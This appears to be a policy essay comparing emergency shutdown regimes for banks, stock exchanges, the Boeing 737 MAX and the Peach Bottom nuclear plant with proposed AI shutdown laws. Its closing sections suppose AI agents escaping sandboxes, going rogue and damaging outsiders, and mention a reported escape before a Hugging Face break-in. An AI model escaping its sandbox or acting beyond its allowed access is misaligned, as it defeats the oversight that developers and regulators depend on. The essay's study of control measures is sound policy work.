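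### Banks and falling capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid all its debts. Losses come out of capital first. When it runs out, further losses fall on depositors or on the government fund that insures them.

American regulators once had wide discretion over banks with too little capital, and preferred to work informally with those banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital requirements. In about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem.

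Later that year, Congress created "prompt corrective action", a system of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. Regulators place each bank in one of five categories, mainly by comparing its capital with its assets. The table shows two of the ratios they use. The first gives risky assets more weight than safe ones, and the second compares the bank's most reliable capital with all its assets.

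| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
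| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. More than 300 banks failed from 2007 onwards, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused a loss to the fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

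That comparison leaves out banks that survived, so it can't show how many the system saved. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But there is little sign that it limited losses to the fund, which was one of its main purposes.

GAO blamed the trigger, a bank's capital, which usually falls only after its loans, earnings or management have deteriorated, and sometimes too late to save the bank. Loan quality and ready cash gave useful earlier warnings. Regulators often knew about the trouble already. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the bank's last days. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger, and they generally agreed.

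Capital was still the main trigger 12 years later, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

Officially, the bank was well capitalised. Its remaining bonds had lost about $15 billion in value as interest rates rose, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. However, accounting rules let it ignore most of that loss because it said it would keep the bonds until they matured. The Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved safety warnings against the bank, but prompt corrective action had not triggered any restrictions.

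The AI Kill Switch Act's harm threshold could lag behind events in the same way. The comparison with banking fails on measurement, because every bank calculates its capital by common rules and reports it each quarter, while nobody has found a single number that shows how close a frontier model is to causing a disaster.

### Trading halts and the rush before them

American stock exchanges automatically stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop it for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The exchanges created the first version of this rule after the 1987 crash to give investors time to think and to find buyers.

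The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% threshold. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% on the first three days and 5.2% on the last. The halts worked as designed, but we can't tell from these figures whether the halts calmed investors, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

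A halt might also cause some of the selling it is meant to stop. An investor who expects a 15-minute halt has a reason to sell before it starts. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that this could make price swings worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled the same problem and found that prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper calls this the "magnet effect" and supports it with an analysis of market data.

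According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the overall effect of halts can be good or bad, depending on how much investors are trading to share risk and how much they are speculating irrationally.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an extreme case of the magnet effect. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The 5% halt took effect on two of the rule's first four days, and China quickly abolished the rule, according to MIT Sloan. On the second day, 7 January, the market reopened after the first halt and fell to the 7% limit within minutes. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the selling the rule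 caused.

Better design might reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt triggered by volatility would have milder side effects than one triggered by price. Circuit breakers are widely used, but the evidence on them is still thin. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call them "ill-understood and understudied".

AI customers could behave like these investors. If a developer announced that it would suspend a model once reported attacks passed a certain number, companies might rush to finish their jobs by running more agents as the number rose, which would make the attacks harder to find. Some customers would also switch to a rival's model. Similarly, in Subrahmanyam's theory, traders move from the main market to a smaller one, where prices become more volatile.

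Stock trading halts are only partly comparable to AI halts. Shareholders own the same shares after a 15-minute trading halt, but an AI halt of that length could interrupt a hospital's work and might still be too short to find a rogue agent. Stock exchanges also halt together, whereas an emergency order would usually apply to one developer.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in the United States on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

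The FAA could have acted much sooner. An analysis it completed on 3 December 2018 found that the flaw, if uncorrected, might cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life, FlightGlobal reported. The agency had issued a directive in November but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told congressional investigators that he had not known about the analysis, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

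After the second 737 Max crash, FAA engineers recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked similar. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's limit. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that senior officials waited for more detailed flight data and that nobody finished the draft. On 11 March, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to justify action.

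By 13 March, about 40 countries had barred the Boeing 737 Max. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reports that Canada joined them that day and the American order followed within hours. President Trump announced the order himself. *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) reports that the FAA's acting head had said a day earlier that there was no basis for grounding the aircraft. He attributed the change to new evidence from the wreckage, which the order combined with better satellite tracking data. That evidence was real, but the timing makes it hard to know how much political pressure mattered.

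The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA had followed its usual process by waiting for data, but that the process was outdated. The inspector general recommended, among other things, that the FAA document how it makes decisions like this, HSToday reported.

The FAA can issue an immediate order whenever it finds an air safety emergency. Its order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) let aircraft already in the air land but not take off again, except on special flights without passengers for storage or repairs. A small airline that disobeyed faced a fine of at most $13,333 per flight, possibly less than it earned from tickets. But any airline that disobeyed could also lose its certificate, and with it the right to fly.

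When the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, airlines still had to install new flight-control and display software and carry out maintenance. The FAA also had to approve each airline's revised pilot training. It kept the authority to certify newly built MAX aircraft instead of delegating it to Boeing.

Past groundings had not made Boeing cautious enough. The FAA grounded the company's 787 in 2013 after battery fires, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). Yet in March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 opposed simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote in an email that the House Transportation Committee published. The training was certain to make the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt, whereas another grounding was only a possibility.

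The FAA acted faster the next time. A panel blew out of a 737-9 on 5 January 2024, killing no one, and the agency grounded 171 aircraft the following day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). However, a hole in the side of an aircraft is much easier to interpret than a software fault.

Every MAX had the same faulty software, just as every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. But the FAA knew where every American MAX was, and an aircraft can't be duplicated by copying a file, as a model can.

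### A nuclear plant with sleeping operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it. The company can contest the order afterwards. The NRC has used this power at least once when there had been no accident.

On 24 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. An investigator interviewed staff over the weekend, and on 31 March the commission ordered the company to shut down the plant's one running reactor within 36 hours. The other was already off for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) says that staff had at times been asleep or otherwise inattentive for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known.

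The plant had a history of violations, including one that led to a $30,000 fine in 1984. The order cited that history to justify closing the plant. The NRC wrote that it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

The company had to submit a detailed plan before it could ask to restart. The NRC gave permission in April 1989, after the company had changed its management, and inspectors supervised the plant's return to full power, according to Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. While the plant was shut, the NRC proposed fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present or former operators. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC had never fined individual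 operators before. Two years without selling the plant's electricity must have hurt the company far more than the fine.

The commission later proposed faster hearings for companies that receive immediate orders. Its current rules also let a company ask it to suspend such an order if the order isn't supported by "adequate evidence", a phrase the FRONTIER Act also uses.

The NRC's order dealt with a slow-moving problem, which was that nobody could trust the people running the plant. An order that takes a week to prepare would be useless against an overheating reactor. For that emergency, reactors have automatic systems that can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds.

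The same power can cover many companies at once, as when the NRC imposed new security measures on a list of licence holders in 2002 (NRC 2002). Unlike a reactor operator, an AI developer needs no federal licence to run its model and can move it to another data centre within hours.

### Speed, triggers and independence

| | Speed | Trigger | Who decides | Conduct beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
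| Banks | Too slow for Silicon Valley Bank | A clear number that lags behind trouble | Regulators, who must take certain steps | Regulators say some banks raised capital |
| Stock markets | Almost instant | A clear number that everyone can see | Nobody, because the halt is automatic | The prospect of a halt may speed up selling |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Three days after the second crash | A broad safety test | The FAA, under political pressure | Boeing resisted extra training despite an earlier grounding |
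| Peach Bottom | Seven days after the tip | A broad safety test | An independent commission | Earlier fines did not prevent the violations |

A clear trigger made a fast response possible only when it measured the problem that needed a response. The stock-market rule is triggered by the fall in prices it is meant to interrupt. The banking rule depends on a bank's capital, but Silicon Valley Bank's immediate problem was that depositors were withdrawing their money.

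The FAA and the NRC both had broad discretion. After the second crash, the FAA kept the MAX flying because it did not yet have enough data to show that the aircraft was unsafe. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because it no longer had enough assurance that the plant was safe, which took less evidence because the company had to justify operating the plant. The two House bills are closer to the FAA's approach, since an official must first find that an incident has occurred or that a catastrophe is imminent.

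They also resemble the FAA in who makes the decision. The president appoints the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and can dismiss them at any time, whereas in 1987 the law protected NRC commissioners from dismissal without good cause. If political pressure had any effect in the MAX case, it hastened a sensible order, but it could just as easily delay one.

The four cases offer little support for deterrence theory's prediction that the threat of a shutdown makes companies careful. They don't include a measure of how many emergencies the threat prevented, and careful companies would rarely appear in records of failures. Still, Boeing and the owner of Peach Bottom both knew that a regulator could stop their operations, and neither prevented the problem.

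### Applying this to software that others depend on

The power to revoke a licence worked better than a large fine. The FAA and NRC could end a company's right to operate, so they did not have to estimate its daily profits to set an effective penalty. Congress could get a similar effect by requiring a licence to run frontier models in large data centres. A cloud provider that ignored an order would then risk its whole business, not just a few million dollars. The licence requirement would not affect stolen or open-weight models running on private machines.

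When regulators ground an aircraft type, they can identify every aircraft the order covers. A shutdown order for AI would need an equally complete list of the model's copies. Inspectors could check the list before an emergency by choosing a few entries and asking the company to shut down those copies.

Banking offers the best model for protecting customers. After regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation moved the bank's deposits to a temporary bank, and customers could access all their money on Monday. The government had to make an exception to cover deposits above the insurance limit, but the corporation had already closed many smaller banks while keeping their essential services running.

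AI would be harder to transfer than bank deposits. A dollar is worth the same at any bank, but a hospital can't assume that another model will read its scans equally well. If the second model had the same weakness as the first, moving everyone to it could also spread the emergency.

GAO's advice to add earlier triggers would suit AI well if the first responses were small. If an agent escaped its sandbox but did no harm, the law could require the developer to pause that test, report the escape within a day and get an outside check before resuming. The law could stop every similar test after a second escape, and suspend the model's internet access if it damaged an outsider. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to pause its tests in late May 2026, well before the Hugging Face break-in.

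A fixed list of triggers would also tempt companies to reclassify events, much as Silicon Valley Bank's accounting kept its losses out of its capital. Officials would therefore also need a broader power, like the one the NRC used at Peach Bottom, to act when a company's reports look fine but its staff have stopped paying attention.
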